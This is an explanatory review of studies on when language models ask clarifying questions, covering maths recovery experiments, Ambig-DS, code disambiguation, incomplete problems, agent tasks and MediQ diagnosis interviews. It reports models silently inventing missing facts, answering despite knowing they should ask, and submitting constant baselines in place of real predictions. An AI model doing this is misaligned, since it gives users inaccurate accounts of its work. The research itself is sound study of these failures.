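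Of the 557 problems, Haiku recovered about 118 with Opus's replies and about 107, or nine tenths as many, in the control, where it answered its own questions. Opus's replies therefore added about 11 problems, or 2 percentage points.

The replies helped most in geometry, by 9 points, but that is only about five problems. This benefit disappeared when the researchers allowed 100 questions instead of ten, with the control recovering 37.9 percent of the geometry problems and the procedure with Opus recovering 36.6 percent.

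Opus's replies probably still help a little, because they raised the recovery rate on all seven problem sets tested when GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, replaced Haiku. The gains ranged from 0.5 to 2.2 points, which is about the size of the variation between runs.

The control doesn't show that asking oneself questions is useful either. A second attempt without self-questioning might recover just as many problems. Rinberg and colleagues tested this only on problems that all three models had solved at first. When Haiku tried these again, it failed 59 percent of the AIME problems and 83 percent of those from Humanity's Last Exam. If correct answers are this unstable, some wrong answers will also become correct by luck.

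The sorting by difficulty is unreliable for the same reason, most clearly on AIME. Opus scored 94.4 percent there overall, or five wrong answers in 90, yet the researchers classed 17 problems as failed by all three models. In one run, Haiku "recovered" 41 percent of those 17 with Opus's replies and the same share with its own.

### Correct answers that the exchange spoils

A model invited to revise its work can also turn a right answer into a wrong one, and the recovery rate does not count these losses. Rinberg and colleagues measured them in a version of the procedure where Haiku asks its questions in two batches of five and a judge can end the exchange early. Haiku lost none of its correct answers on GSM8K, but it lost 7.3 percent in algebra and 11.3 percent in geometry.

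All three models had solved about 928 of the 1,187 algebra problems, so a loss of 7.3 percent would be about 68 problems. Among the other 259, the main version of the procedure produced about 101 correct answers. If it loses as many correct answers as the version with the judge, its net gain in algebra is about 33 problems rather than 101. Haiku lost slightly more, 8.7 percent, when it answered its own questions, so Opus's replies did not cause the losses.

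### What Opus could see

Rinberg and colleagues write in their main text that Opus had the correct answer when it answered questions. In an appendix, however, they write that Opus relied on its own solution in the runs that produced the main results, and was given the correct answer only in a separate test. The appendix is more likely to be right, because the same results appear in a comparison that the researchers describe as using Opus's own solutions.

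The difference affects how well the result would apply in practice, where nobody can give Opus the correct answer. When Opus was given the correct answer, the average recovery rate across the eight sets was 26.6 percent with its replies and 23.9 percent in the control. These averages cover all the problems that at least one model had failed, including those no model had solved. In the two-batch version, Opus had to work from its own solution, and its replies gave almost no advantage: the averages were 22.0 percent with them and 21.9 percent in the control.

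That version also added the judge, which often stopped the exchange after five questions, so the missing answer may not explain the whole drop. With a judge that instead compared Haiku's work with Opus's solution, the advantage was 1.8 points.

### Recoveries that the replies cannot explain

The written exchanges also suggest that much of the benefit came from Haiku reconsidering the problem. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), a companion post by Rinberg, reports that in 31 percent of the recovered problems, Opus answered "yes" to every question, so Haiku changed its answer even though no reply had pointed to a mistake. In another 37 percent, Opus confirmed most of the steps but corrected one or two misunderstandings, which is how the procedure is meant to work. For example, Haiku asked whether "10 times more" in a word problem meant adding ten times the number, and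 Opus said no.

Rinberg and colleagues also print five full exchanges, all from recovered problems with both "yes" and "no" replies. In two of the five, the reply they credit with the correction is false.

The first is a shopping problem from GSM8K. John buys food for $5 and other goods for $10, and the other goods carry a 10 percent tax, so he pays $16. Haiku's first answer was wrong, but in its ninth question it asked whether $16 was the correct total of $5 and $11. Opus answered no, and Haiku then gave $16 as its final answer. Rinberg and colleagues write that the reply revealed an arithmetic error, but 5 plus 11 is 16. Haiku wrote all its questions before seeing any reply, so it had already found the right total while writing them.

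The second is an AIME problem about polynomials of the form

p(x) = x³ + ax² + bx + c

where a, b and c are whole numbers from −20 to 20. The task is to count those for which exactly one whole number m other than 2 gives p(m) = p(2). Since c appears on both sides of that equation, it cancels, so each suitable pair of a and b works with all 41 values of c. There are 18 suitable pairs, and 18 × 41 is 738, the correct answer. Haiku asked whether c could take all 41 values and whether the answer was the number of pairs times 41. Opus said no to both questions, and Haiku still reached 738.

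A false "no" may have made Haiku check its work again, but then the benefit came from doubt, not from information in the reply. In a third exchange, about a programming task, Opus contradicted itself. It said that the program should not compare values from different groups, and later that it could pool the values from all the groups in one list. Five exchanges are too few to estimate how often Opus was wrong, but they show that a recovery after a "no" doesn't prove that the "no" was correct or that it caused the recovery.

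### Ten bits could have carried the whole answer

The answer to an AIME problem is always a whole number from 0 to 999. Ten yes/no replies can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, so Haiku could have planned ten questions in advance, each asking for one binary digit of the answer. This would have solved every problem if the answerer knew the solution and replied correctly, but Haiku recovered 7 percent. An older version of Haiku recovered none of 87 AIME problems, whether Opus or the model itself answered the questions.

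Asking for digits would be leakage, and the procedure steered Haiku towards questions about its reasoning. The comparison still shows that the ten-bit limit did not hold Haiku back. The same is true of GPQA, where two yes/no questions can identify one of four options.

Haiku's questions carried far less than ten bits because it mostly asked for confirmation. If a questioner is 90 percent sure the reply will be "yes", the reply provides at most 0.47 bits on average. Ten such replies provide at most 4.7 bits, and less if several questions check the same assumption. In the shopping problem, Haiku used its first five questions to confirm that milk and eggs are food and that light bulbs, cups and roach traps are not.

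The companion post describes two typical failures. In one, Haiku checks every step of a solution whose starting point is wrong. Opus confirms the steps, but Haiku never asks about the mistake. In the other, Haiku is too confused to ask about anything relevant. On programming tasks, for example, it asked whether to add labels for data types or to reject negative inputs when the bug was somewhere else.

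Asking 100 questions of the same kind instead of ten did not help much. With Opus's replies, Haiku recovered about 122 of the 557 problems, up from 118. The control, which used Haiku's replies, rose from 107 to 117, so the extra replies from Opus helped no more than extra replies from Haiku.

Haiku recovered more problems, about 141, when Opus wrote the questions. The recovery rate rose from 37.9 to 51.5 percent on MBPP and from 7.9 to 13.1 percent on Humanity's Last Exam. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that Haiku's own questions had limited how many problems it recovered, because Opus is better at spotting where Haiku's work goes wrong.

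That is probably part of the explanation, but Opus's questions can also help Haiku directly. If Opus asks, "Should the program compare only values within the same group?", the question itself suggests the correction. Haiku reads the full text of all ten questions, and that text can hold much more information than ten one-bit replies. The higher recovery rates therefore overstate what Haiku could achieve by learning to ask better questions, because it would have to think of the right issue itself.

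Even Opus's questions did not help everywhere. They made no difference in geometry, and on AIME the recovery rate stayed slightly below the control's.

Yue and colleagues found much larger gains on hard mathematics, even when compared with repeated sampling. Their questioners could react to each reply and their judge had a full derivation, whereas Haiku asked all its questions in one batch and Opus probably had only its own solution. The two studies also used different models and problems, so we can't tell which of these differences matters most.

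### Questions to a copy of the same model

In most of the tests in *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) did not use a stronger model. A *student* model works on a mathematics problem and asks questions of a *teacher*, which is usually the same model with the same information. This main condition is close to a self-answering control, because any improvement must come from the additional computation.

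The student writes its solution in steps. At certain points the system pauses it and has it draft several questions that test its latest step. The system sends one to the teacher, which must reply briefly without revealing the final answer or saying whether an answer is correct. The student then rewrites the step using the reply and continues.

Luo and colleagues tested Alibaba's open model Qwen3 in three sizes (1.7, 4 and 14 billion parameters) and Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open model trained to reason at length. The problems came from GSM8K, MATH and the 2024 AIME. In most conditions, each model attempted every problem five times, and its most frequent answer counted as its final answer.

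### Predicting success before the reply

Luo and colleagues' system decides when the student should ask by using the student's *hidden state*, the list of numbers from which the model computes its next word. They trained a *probe*, a small separate network, to estimate from these numbers how likely the student is to finish with the correct answer. The probe uses the hidden state from just before the student writes a question and again from just after, and makes its estimate before the teacher replies.

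The researchers collected partial solutions to 130 problems, had the student ask questions about them, and let it finish the solution five times after each question. They then trained the probe to predict the share of correct endings.

At each pause, the probe estimates the chance of success for every question the student has drafted. If the lowest estimate is 60 percent or less, the student asks the question with the highest estimate. The rule depends on the lowest estimate because a single low one shows that the student could still go wrong from this point.

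This rule differs from choosing questions by expected information gain. A question scores well if the probe predicts that the student will succeed after asking it, even if the student could have foreseen the reply. A question whose reply is very uncertain might be more informative and still score badly.

The probe's estimates contain real but limited information. Luo and colleagues report its accuracy as a *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where 0 is perfect and a constant guess of 50 percent scores 0.25. Their main text gives 0.121 to 0.157 for the Qwen3 models, while their appendix gives 0.195 to 0.209. Neither range is impressive by itself, since a constant guess of 90 percent would score 0.09 for a model that solves nine problems in ten. The appendix also gives correlations between the probe's estimate and actual correctness,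 which are more informative. They range from 0.24 to 0.33 for the Qwen3 models, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Luo and colleagues see this as evidence that the student diagnoses its own work while it writes a question. They found that the two states together predict success better than either alone, which supports the idea that writing the question adds something. But part of the signal may reflect the problem's difficulty, and predicting success doesn't show that the question made success more likely.

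### Accuracy with and without questions

The researchers tried two schedules. The fixed schedule checks the probe's scores every five steps. The adaptive schedule checks them only at steps that get a low score from a *process reward model*, a model trained to grade each step of a mathematical solution. The table compares the adaptive schedule with no intervention, for Qwen3 in its ordinary mode, which does not reason at length before answering.

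| Model | GSM8K | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.9 → 86.1% | 76.5 → 76.9% | 16.7 → 13.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.6 → 93.1% | 86.6 → 85.6% | 36.7 → 30.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.0 → 95.4% | 88.5 → 89.1% | 43.3 → 36.7% |

Accuracy rose in four of the nine cases and fell in five. On GSM8K, Luo and colleagues consider only Qwen3-4B's gain significant. All three models did worse on AIME, but the test has just 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 points and the 95 percent confidence intervals extend about 15 points either way. Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell by 6.6 points, or two problems, and its interval runs from 27 to 60 percent without questions and from 20 to 53 percent with them.

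The fixed schedule used many more tokens and was no more helpful. On MATH, Qwen3-1.7B used about six times as many tokens as it did without questions, and its accuracy fell from 76.5 to 75.9 percent.

The results look better when the models reason at length before they answer, but the questions cannot have produced the gains. Qwen3-14B rose from 80.0 to 86.7 percent on AIME, and Qwen3-4B from 76.7 to 80.0, which is again a difference of only one or two problems. In both cases, the average number of questions that reached the teacher rounds to 0.0 per problem.

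Only Olmo-3-7B-Think on MATH showed a clear improvement. Its accuracy rose from 91.2 to 97.0 percent, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. It asked an average of 0.3 questions per problem and used about 50 percent more tokens than without the intervention. Luo and colleagues did not give the baseline as many tokens, so more computation might have produced the same gain without any questions.

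### As much harm as rescue

To find out why accuracy barely changed, Luo and colleagues looked at the 539 cases, out of 3,839, where the adaptive schedule led to a question in ordinary mode. The model's most frequent answer without questions was wrong in 277 of these cases and correct in 262.

The system was fairly good at finding cases that were wrong to begin with. Such cases made up 51 percent of interventions with the probe and the process reward model, compared with 21 percent when the researchers intervened on nearly every problem.

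Intervening was much less successful. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of correct solutions. Luo and colleagues grouped the cases by how many of the model's five original attempts agreed on the answer, which indicates how confident the model was.

| Original attempts that agreed | Answer was correct | Answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Two or fewer | +4.7 (30 cases) | +5.6 (168 cases) |
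| Three | +2.6 (39 cases) | +6.2 (45 cases) |
| Four | −5.5 (58 cases) | +8.3 (36 cases) |
| All five | −13.8 (135 cases) | +19.3 (28 cases) |

Averaged over all the cases, problems with a wrong answer gained 7.4 points and problems with a correct answer lost 7.4. Since the two groups were almost equal in size, the net gain was 0.2 points where the model asked a question and 0.03 points over all 3,839 cases.

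With gains and losses this evenly matched, asking helps only if more than half of the selected answers are wrong. Slightly more than half were wrong on the adaptive schedule. On the fixed schedule, only 30 percent were wrong, and accuracy in the selected cases fell by 1.3 points.

Better detection alone would not change much. If the system had intervened only on the 277 wrong answers and left the 262 correct ones alone, and the student had corrected wrong answers at the same rate, overall accuracy would have risen by about half a percentage point. The student usually failed to repair a wrong solution even when the system had correctly identified it. Among the 168 least confident wrong answers, 136 changed after the intervention, but the share of correct solutions rose by only 5.6 points, so most of the changes led to another wrong answer.

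Some of the gains and losses are probably due to chance, since new attempts can't do better than five correct originals or worse than five wrong ones. Having the student rewrite the same steps without asking a question or getting a reply would show how much of the gains and losses came from asking.

Luo and colleagues suggest that a question signals doubt, which the student takes as a sign that its work needs changing. This is plausible because the instructions told the student to "stress-test" its step, and many of its questions challenged facts that the problem had already settled. One was whether the reasoning would hold if a hall contained 1,001 students instead of 1,000. Such a question can distract a student that had the original calculation right, without being able to reveal an error in it.

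The teacher seldom identified an error. In a rough classification based on particular phrases, it confirmed the student's work in 25 percent of its replies on MATH in ordinary mode and corrected it in 6 percent. This method left two thirds of the replies unclassified, so the true rate of correction may be higher. But a teacher with the same abilities as the student is likely to share many of its mistakes.

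The researchers also had a stronger teacher, Qwen3-14B, answer Qwen3-1.7B's questions on GSM8K and MATH. On the fixed schedule, the small model did worse with this teacher than with a copy of itself. On the adaptive schedule, the stronger teacher improved its results slightly. Even a more capable model's replies can hurt performance if they interrupt a student that was on the right track.

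## One clarifying question before an ambiguous task

A model can't work out what a user meant by answering its own questions, though Haiku could sometimes find hidden facts in mathematics that way. If a manager asks for a forecast of "the value" and the spreadsheet has two columns of values, the model can learn which column the manager meant by asking one question, but not by thinking longer.

### How Ambig-DS hides the user's intention

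*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) builds such cases from contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. In each task, a model receives past examples and writes a program that learns from them to predict a missing value in new ones. *Ambig-DS* keeps the original tasks and adds an ambiguous copy of each.

In 51 tasks they hid the *target*, the quantity to predict. They renamed the target column val_1 or val_2 and gave the other name to a decoy. To make the decoy, they scored each row using columns that had little to do with the target, then assigned the target's own values in order of that score, so the lowest-scoring row got the lowest value. The decoy therefore holds the same values as the target in a different order. They also added noise so that a standard method could predict both columns about equally well,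 although a clear difference remained in seven tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote the instructions so that they no longer named the target.

Six methods of guessing the right column, some using strong language models, succeeded in 49 to 63 percent of the tasks, which is not reliably better than chance. A model that considers only these two columns therefore has about 1 bit of uncertainty, which one yes/no question can remove.

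In 61 other tasks, the researchers hid the *objective*, the rule for scoring the predictions, and the instructions mentioned only "a standard evaluation procedure". The best predictions depend on the rule. For example, one task is to predict which online requests for a free pizza succeeded, scored by how often a successful request gets a higher predicted probability than an unsuccessful one. Without knowing this, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted only zeros and ones, which discards most of the ranking, and its score fell from 0.589 to 0.340. When it could ask about the scoring, it reached 0.609.

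In the asking condition, the model first inspects the data but is not allowed to train anything. It then writes one question of under 50 words, or NONE, and stops. The answerer, Claude Haiku 4.6, knows the hidden fact and replies truthfully in one or two sentences, but only to the literal question. If the target is hidden and the model asks about the scoring rule, the answerer explains the rule without mentioning the target. The answerer also refuses to give modelling advice.

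### Predicting bike rentals

One original task is to predict the number of bikes rented in each hour from the weather, season and time. The training data have a column called "count", which is the sum of two other columns, one for casual riders and one for registered riders. In the ambiguous copy, "count" was renamed val_1, the decoy was renamed val_2, and the weather and season columns were renamed f_01 to f_08. The casual and registered rider columns were removed.

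Gemini 3 Flash assumed that val_1 and val_2 were counts of casual and registered riders. It added them, trained a program to predict the sum and submitted the result without mentioning any doubt. Its score fell from 0.937 to 0.692. The data gave reason to doubt that assumption, because val_1 and val_2 contain exactly the same set of values, which would be very unlikely for two groups of riders. When the model could ask a question, the answerer identified the target and the score returned to 0.937.

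### Scores with and without a question

The table gives average scores under three conditions: full information, the ambiguous task with no question allowed, and the ambiguous task with one question allowed. For hidden targets, 0 is the score of a simple baseline and 1 is the best known result. The objective tasks use a different scale, so their scores can't be compared with those for hidden targets.

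| Model | Target: full / no question / question | Objective: full / no question / question |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.63 / 0.44 / 0.61 | 0.31 / 0.22 / 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.49 / 0.39 / 0.45 | 0.11 / 0.05 / 0.10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.56 / 0.32 / 0.52 | 0.27 / 0.23 / 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.64 / 0.49 / 0.60 | 0.27 / 0.23 / 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 / 0.32 / 0.52 | 0.26 / 0.22 / 0.26 |

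On average across the five models, asking one question recovered about three quarters of the loss from a hidden target and nearly all of the smaller loss from a hidden objective. For hidden targets, the replies almost certainly caused the recovery. Gemini 3 Flash predicted the intended target in 43 percent of tasks without a question and 96 percent with one. Extra thinking could hardly have produced that increase if the columns were as hard to tell apart as the tests suggest.

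The full-information score isn't an exact ceiling for the target tasks, because the ambiguous copies also hide the names of the other columns. Some of the remaining gap may come from these missing names, since identifying the target doesn't reveal which column is the temperature.

A few tasks may also have been less ambiguous than intended. When models chose the right target without asking, they averaged between 0.70 and 0.85, far above their full-information averages. If they had been guessing blindly, the two averages should have been similar. Stoisser and colleagues attribute the difference to tasks whose target was easier to work out, which implies that some clues remained after the editing.

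### Failing to ask, asking badly and ignoring the answer

When they weren't invited to ask, the models stated their assumption and offered to change it in at most 4 percent of runs. Gemini 3 Flash noted the ambiguity in its reasoning or code in 64 percent of the hidden-target tasks, but never offered the user a choice in its final answer. In tasks with a missing objective, the models almost never noticed the ambiguity.

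The scores in the table come from a neutral instruction, under which the model may ask one question or write NONE. Stoisser and colleagues also tried a strict instruction, in which they told the model to ask only if it could not solve the task from the prompt and the data, and warned of a penalty for unnecessary questions. The next table shows how often each model asked under the neutral and strict instructions.

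| Model | Target hidden | Target stated | Objective hidden | Objective stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98 → 96% | 88 → 2% | 95 → 16% | 95 → 5% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 100 → 51% | 98 → 8% | 79 → 0% | 87 → 5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 → 67% | 100 → 2% | 100 → 5% | 100 → 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 → 94% | 51 → 0% | 100 → 70% | 33 → 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94 → 33% | 65 → 4% | 100 → 0% | 87 → 0% |

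Under the strict instruction, the main problem was failing to ask. GPT-5.4 asked about none of the 61 hidden objectives. Models rarely asked about the wrong topic. Gemini 3 Flash did so on 8 percent of the hidden-objective tasks, and the rate was 2 percent or less everywhere else. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better than the others, asking about nearly every hidden target and most hidden objectives, and never asking when the task was clear.

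Under the neutral instruction, nearly every model asked, so failing to ask can't explain most of the remaining wrong targets. GPT-5.4 Nano asked in all 51 hidden-target tasks and still predicted the wrong target in about nine. GPT-5.4 failed to ask in about three and was wrong in about 12, so at least nine of its errors followed a question. Either these models asked about something else and the literal answerer didn't correct them, or they learned the target and didn't use it. Stoisser and colleagues do not report which. The other three models predicted the wrong target in only 2 to 4 percent of runs after getting the chance to ask.

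In 33 percent of the objective tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a constant or a copied baseline instead of real predictions, whether or not it could ask a question. Stoisser and colleagues count this as a response to ambiguity. But the model's score with a question matched its full-information score, so it probably does this about as often when the instructions state the objective.

### Choosing which detail of a program to ask about

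Once a model notices that Ambig-DS has hidden the target, the right question is obvious. A request for a program can leave several details open at once, so the model also has to decide which one to ask about. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, choose by expected information gain:

1. The model writes a sample of programs that fit the request.
2. It drafts five questions, each of which is a test input for the program.
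3. A computer runs every program on every input.
4. The method picks the input whose outputs divide the programs most evenly.
5. The answerer gives the correct output, and the method discards the programs that disagree.

One request in their tests is for a function that removes "all elements that occur more than once" from a list. This could mean deleting every copy of a repeated number or keeping one copy. Suppose that five of ten sampled programs delete every copy and the other five keep one. All ten return the same output for the list 1, 2, 3, so asking about it gains no information. For the list 4, 4, 3, 5, 5, five programs return just 3 and five return 4, 3, 5, so asking about it gains 1 bit of information.

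The method treats all sampled programs as equally likely. Kobalczyk and colleagues argue that a model's own probabilities reflect what most users want, which may not be what this user wants. They found support for this in an animal-guessing game, scored from 0 to 10 by how high the model ranked the right animal. After ten questions, GPT-3.5 scored 6.2 with equal probabilities, 4.1 with its own probabilities and 4.9 when it wrote each question without calculating anything.

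For programs, a reference solution answered the questions. The table shows the share of correct programs on 47 problems from APPS, a collection of competition-level coding tasks. The plain method prompts the model directly for a useful test input.

| Model | No question | One question: plain / chosen by gain | Four questions: plain / chosen by gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 32–33% | 51.3 / 58.4% | 69.7 / 77.3% |
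| GPT-4o-mini | 35–36% | 59.2 / 68.0% | 75.1 / 87.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 38% | 57.1 / 63.4% | 73.5 / 81.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9–10% | 21.8 / 25.3% | 39.2 / 50.7% |

Most of the improvement came from asking questions at all. Choosing questions by information gain added 4 to 9 points after one question and 8 to 12 after four. It helped less on the easier HumanEval problems, where GPT-4o-mini reached about 84 percent with either method after four questions.

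These gains aren't all due to clearer requests. The researchers selected problems that models sometimes failed, and some of those were hard rather than ambiguous. A correct test case helps even when the problem is clear, because it exposes faulty programs. The information-gain method also uses more computation. Giving the plain questioner the same sampled programs would reveal whether it needs the information-gain calculation or only the programs.

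### Mathematics problems with a missing premise

In *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning models, which think at length before answering, notice when a problem is incomplete. They made 1,311 incomplete problems by removing either a premise or the goal from existing ones. For example, one complete problem gives a bicycle's speed as 20 feet per minute and asks for it in inches per second. One incomplete version leaves out the speed, and another leaves out the question.

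The study tested five models from early 2025: DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Plus, o3-mini, Grok 3 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Given only the problem, the models asked for a missing premise in 19 to 34 percent of cases and usually asked for a missing goal less often. Explicitly telling them to ask if necessary raised the rate for missing premises to between 44 and 56 percent. Needless questions about complete problems stayed at 8 percent or below.

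DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Plus also output their reasoning. In about a fifth to a quarter of the cases where they failed to ask for a missing premise, they noted in their reasoning that they needed to ask, but answered anyway. In about three quarters, they tried to fill the gap, for example by assuming a value. When the goal was missing, they nearly always invented one. Failing to ask also wasted computation. On the easier problems, with the explicit instruction, DeepSeek-R1 wrote about twice as much reasoning when it didn't ask for a missing premise as it did on complete problems. When it did ask, it wrote about 40 percent less than on complete problems.

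Nobody replied to these questions, so the experiment measures willingness to ask, not whether asking helped. It also gives no credit for other sensible responses, such as a formula that contains the unknown speed. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores each type of response on 274 incomplete problems. A model gets 0 for silently inventing the missing fact, 25 for stating an assumption, 50 for declining to answer, 75 for a formula and 100 for asking. GPT-5 averaged 20, less than it would have scored by stating an assumption every time. The ten other results listed, from several model families, ranged from 4 to 12.

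Training may be part of the cause. Tong and colleagues found that training the small model Qwen3-8B only on solvable problems lowered its score from 23 to 9, while rewarding it for better responses to incomplete problems raised the score to 52. A model that always declined would score 50, so Qwen3-8B may not have learned to ask.

### Agents that change files and use tools

Newer models still seldom ask clarifying questions on longer tasks. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 48 computer tasks such as setting the access permissions for a folder. Each task had one version with complete instructions and six with something vague or missing. The models succeeded in 76.5 percent of runs with complete instructions.

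When the goal was missing, the success rate fell to 12.5 percent, and the models asked for clarification in 32 percent of runs. They asked in 12 to 16 percent of runs when the instructions were unclear about which data or tools to use, and in only 5 to 6 percent when they were unclear about what the model was forbidden to do. When a prohibition was missing, the models finished 77.5 percent of the tasks but broke the unstated rule every time. The design partly explains that result, because the models may have had no sign that a rule was missing.

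The models received no replies, so Huang, Li and colleagues estimated what replies would have achieved. For each run in which a model asked a question, they substituted that model's average result on the complete version of the task. This would raise the success rate from 12.5 to 36.6 percent when the goal was missing, but only from 0 to 3.2 percent when a prohibition was missing. The estimates are probably optimistic, because even a poor question counts as obtaining all the missing information.

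How often a model asks also depends on its *harness*, the software that passes it information and carries out its actions. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47 percent of the incomplete runs with one harness and 3 percent with another.

### The cost of asking when nothing is unclear

A question takes the user's time and delays the work. It is worth asking when

probability that the answer matters × improvement if it does > cost of asking

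Kobalczyk and colleagues include a cost for asking in their formula, but they assign every question the same cost and their method always asks a fixed number of questions, so the cost never stops it from asking.

Ambig-DS has no penalty for asking a question under the neutral instruction, so even a model that can recognise a clear task can sensibly ask every time. The content of the needless questions is more informative. When the instructions already stated the target, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked about matters of taste in 88 percent of tasks. When the instructions already stated the objective, Gemini 3 Flash asked for modelling advice or other help outside the answerer's role in 85 percent of tasks.

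Half of the Ambig-DS tasks are ambiguous, which makes needless questions look less common than they might be in practice. Suppose instead that ten of every 100 requests have a hidden target. At the rates in the table, GPT-5.4 would ask roughly nine useful questions and 59 needless ones under the neutral instruction, but three useful and four needless ones under the strict instruction. The neutral instruction would thus add about six useful questions and 55 needless ones. Since a question raised GPT-5.4's score on an ambiguous task by about 0.2, the extra questions are worthwhile only if the inconvenience of each to the user is less than about 0.02 on the same scale. Under the strict instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro would ask nine useful questions and no needless ones.

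Training a model to ask can make it ask too often. Huang, Qin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on examples of good questions and correct answers, without the reasoning behind them. On the harder problems, it asked for 78 percent of the missing premises, but it also needlessly asked about 13 percent of the complete problems, compared with 5 percent for the official reasoning version. When the training examples included reasoning, the model asked for fewer missing premises (57 percent) and asked about fewer complete problems (8 percent). The researchers see a conflict between long reasoning and asking. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) gives some reason to think the conflict may be avoidable, because its training on incomplete problems slightly improved results on hard complete ones.

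A high rate of asking therefore doesn't prove good judgement. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains models to weigh the value of a question, reports two figures for this reason. Its model asked a question in response to 85.6 percent of vague instructions, and it chose correctly between asking and answering in 83.95 percent of all cases, including clear ones. Other methods that asked at similar rates differed substantially in how often they chose correctly.

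## Interviewing a patient before a diagnosis

In Ambig-DS, one reply could settle which column to predict, but a diagnosis usually depends on several missing facts, and the patient may not know which ones matter. Researchers have studied diagnosis more than any other practical use of question-asking. In some of their experiments, models that could question the patient did worse than models that answered immediately.

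### Exam cases with most of the record hidden

*MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) turns multiple-choice medical exam questions into interviews. In one question, a 40-year-old woman has trouble sleeping, and the model must choose which of four drugs would treat her best. The original question also describes her mood, weight and drinking, but the interview version gives only her age, sex and main complaint. At each turn, the model either asks a simulated patient a question or chooses an answer. Most cases come from MedQA, a set of questions like those in US medical licensing exams, and another 140 are about skin diseases.

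GPT-3.5 played the patient and had access to the full record. When it replied freely, the record supported only 56 percent of its statements. Li and colleagues therefore split each record into single facts and had GPT-3.5 reply by selecting the relevant ones, which raised the figure to 89 percent.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the MedQA cases in *MediQ*. "Options only" means the model saw the question and the possible answers but nothing about the patient.

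| Model | Options only | Opening information | May ask | Asks when unsure | Full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 40.4 | 52.0 | 33.0 | 45.8 | 68.1 |
| Llama-3-70B | 46.3 | 58.5 | 55.1 | 60.9 | 84.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 36.7 | 45.6 | 42.2 | 50.2 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4 | 42.2 | 54.5 | 55.4 | 66.1 | 79.7 |

Being able to ask questions lowered the accuracy of three models and barely changed GPT-4's. On the skin cases, it raised GPT-4's accuracy from 67.9 to 73.6 percent, but the two weakest models again did worse than when they answered directly.

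The questions can't account for the whole loss in accuracy, because the models answered most cases without asking any. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell by 19 points. If that loss came only from the minority of cases in which it asked something, and those cases were of average difficulty, its accuracy in them must have fallen from 52 percent to 14 or less, which is below the 25 percent expected from picking one of four answers at random. The instructions that offered a choice between asking and answering probably caused some of the loss.

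When the models did ask questions, they often repeated them or requested facts that the record didn't contain. Li and colleagues edited GPT-3.5's finished interviews to see how much this mattered. Removing the repeated questions raised its accuracy by about 2 points. When they also rewrote the dialogue as a paragraph, accuracy reached about 48 percent, compared with 42 for the original interviews and 46 for direct answering. The interviews had therefore produced some useful information, but GPT-3.5 used it poorly when it was presented as a conversation.

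### Asking only when unsure

The "asks when unsure" column shows the results after Li and colleagues added a separate confidence judgement. Before each turn, the model describes the information it has and rates its confidence on a five-point scale. It does this three times, and the system averages the ratings. The model asks a question if the average is below a threshold and answers otherwise.

With this addition, GPT-4 scored 66.1 percent, closing 46 percent of the gap between its scores with the opening information and with the full record. Llama-3-70B closed only 9 percent of its own gap, and Llama-3-8B still scored lower than when it answered immediately.

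The judgement helped by making the models continue the interview for longer when they lacked information, whereas asking every patient a fixed number of questions reduced accuracy once that number became too high. It also improved the questions, because the model could read its own explanation before writing the next question. In one example, the model wrote that the patient had not mentioned any history of liver disease, and then asked about yellowing skin, abdominal pain and dark urine.

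The models also used more computation when they wrote three assessments at every turn than when they answered directly, so the patient's replies may not account for all of GPT-4's 11.6-point gain. Li and colleagues tried a range of thresholds and reported the best result for each setting, which may slightly overstate the gain.

### Correct answers from the opening information

These scores have a more basic problem, which is that a newer model can get many of the cases right without asking any questions. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the MediQ cases to Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters that reasons before it answers, and did not let it ask anything. From the opening information alone, it got 58 to 60 percent of the MedQA cases and 69 percent of the skin cases right. With the full record, it got 86 to 88 percent of the MedQA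 cases and 91 percent of the skin cases right.

Correct guesses from the opening information can hide differences in skill at asking questions. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 cases right from the opening alone and 88 from the full record. If more information never makes a right answer wrong, questions can improve the result in only 28 cases. A poor questioner that uncovers the deciding facts in a quarter of those cases gets 67 right in total, and a good one that uncovers them in three quarters gets 81. If the model got none right from the opening, the same two levels of skill would give 22 and 66 correct answers, so guessing reduces the gap between them from 44 cases to 14.

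Comparisons between different models are even less reliable. Without asking any questions, Qwen3-30B did about as well on MedQA as Llama-3-70B did with its best interviews, and better than GPT-3.5 did with its own. Ranking models by final accuracy would therefore put one that asked nothing above one that gathered useful information.

The cases are easy to guess, partly because the answer options reveal a lot. The models in *MediQ* scored 37 to 46 percent on MedQA without knowing anything about the patient. The opening complaint also points to the most common explanation, which is often right. Doctors use this too, but a patient with an uncommon illness most needs further questions. Li and colleagues found that models with little information tended to choose the most common option instead of adapting their answer to the patient.

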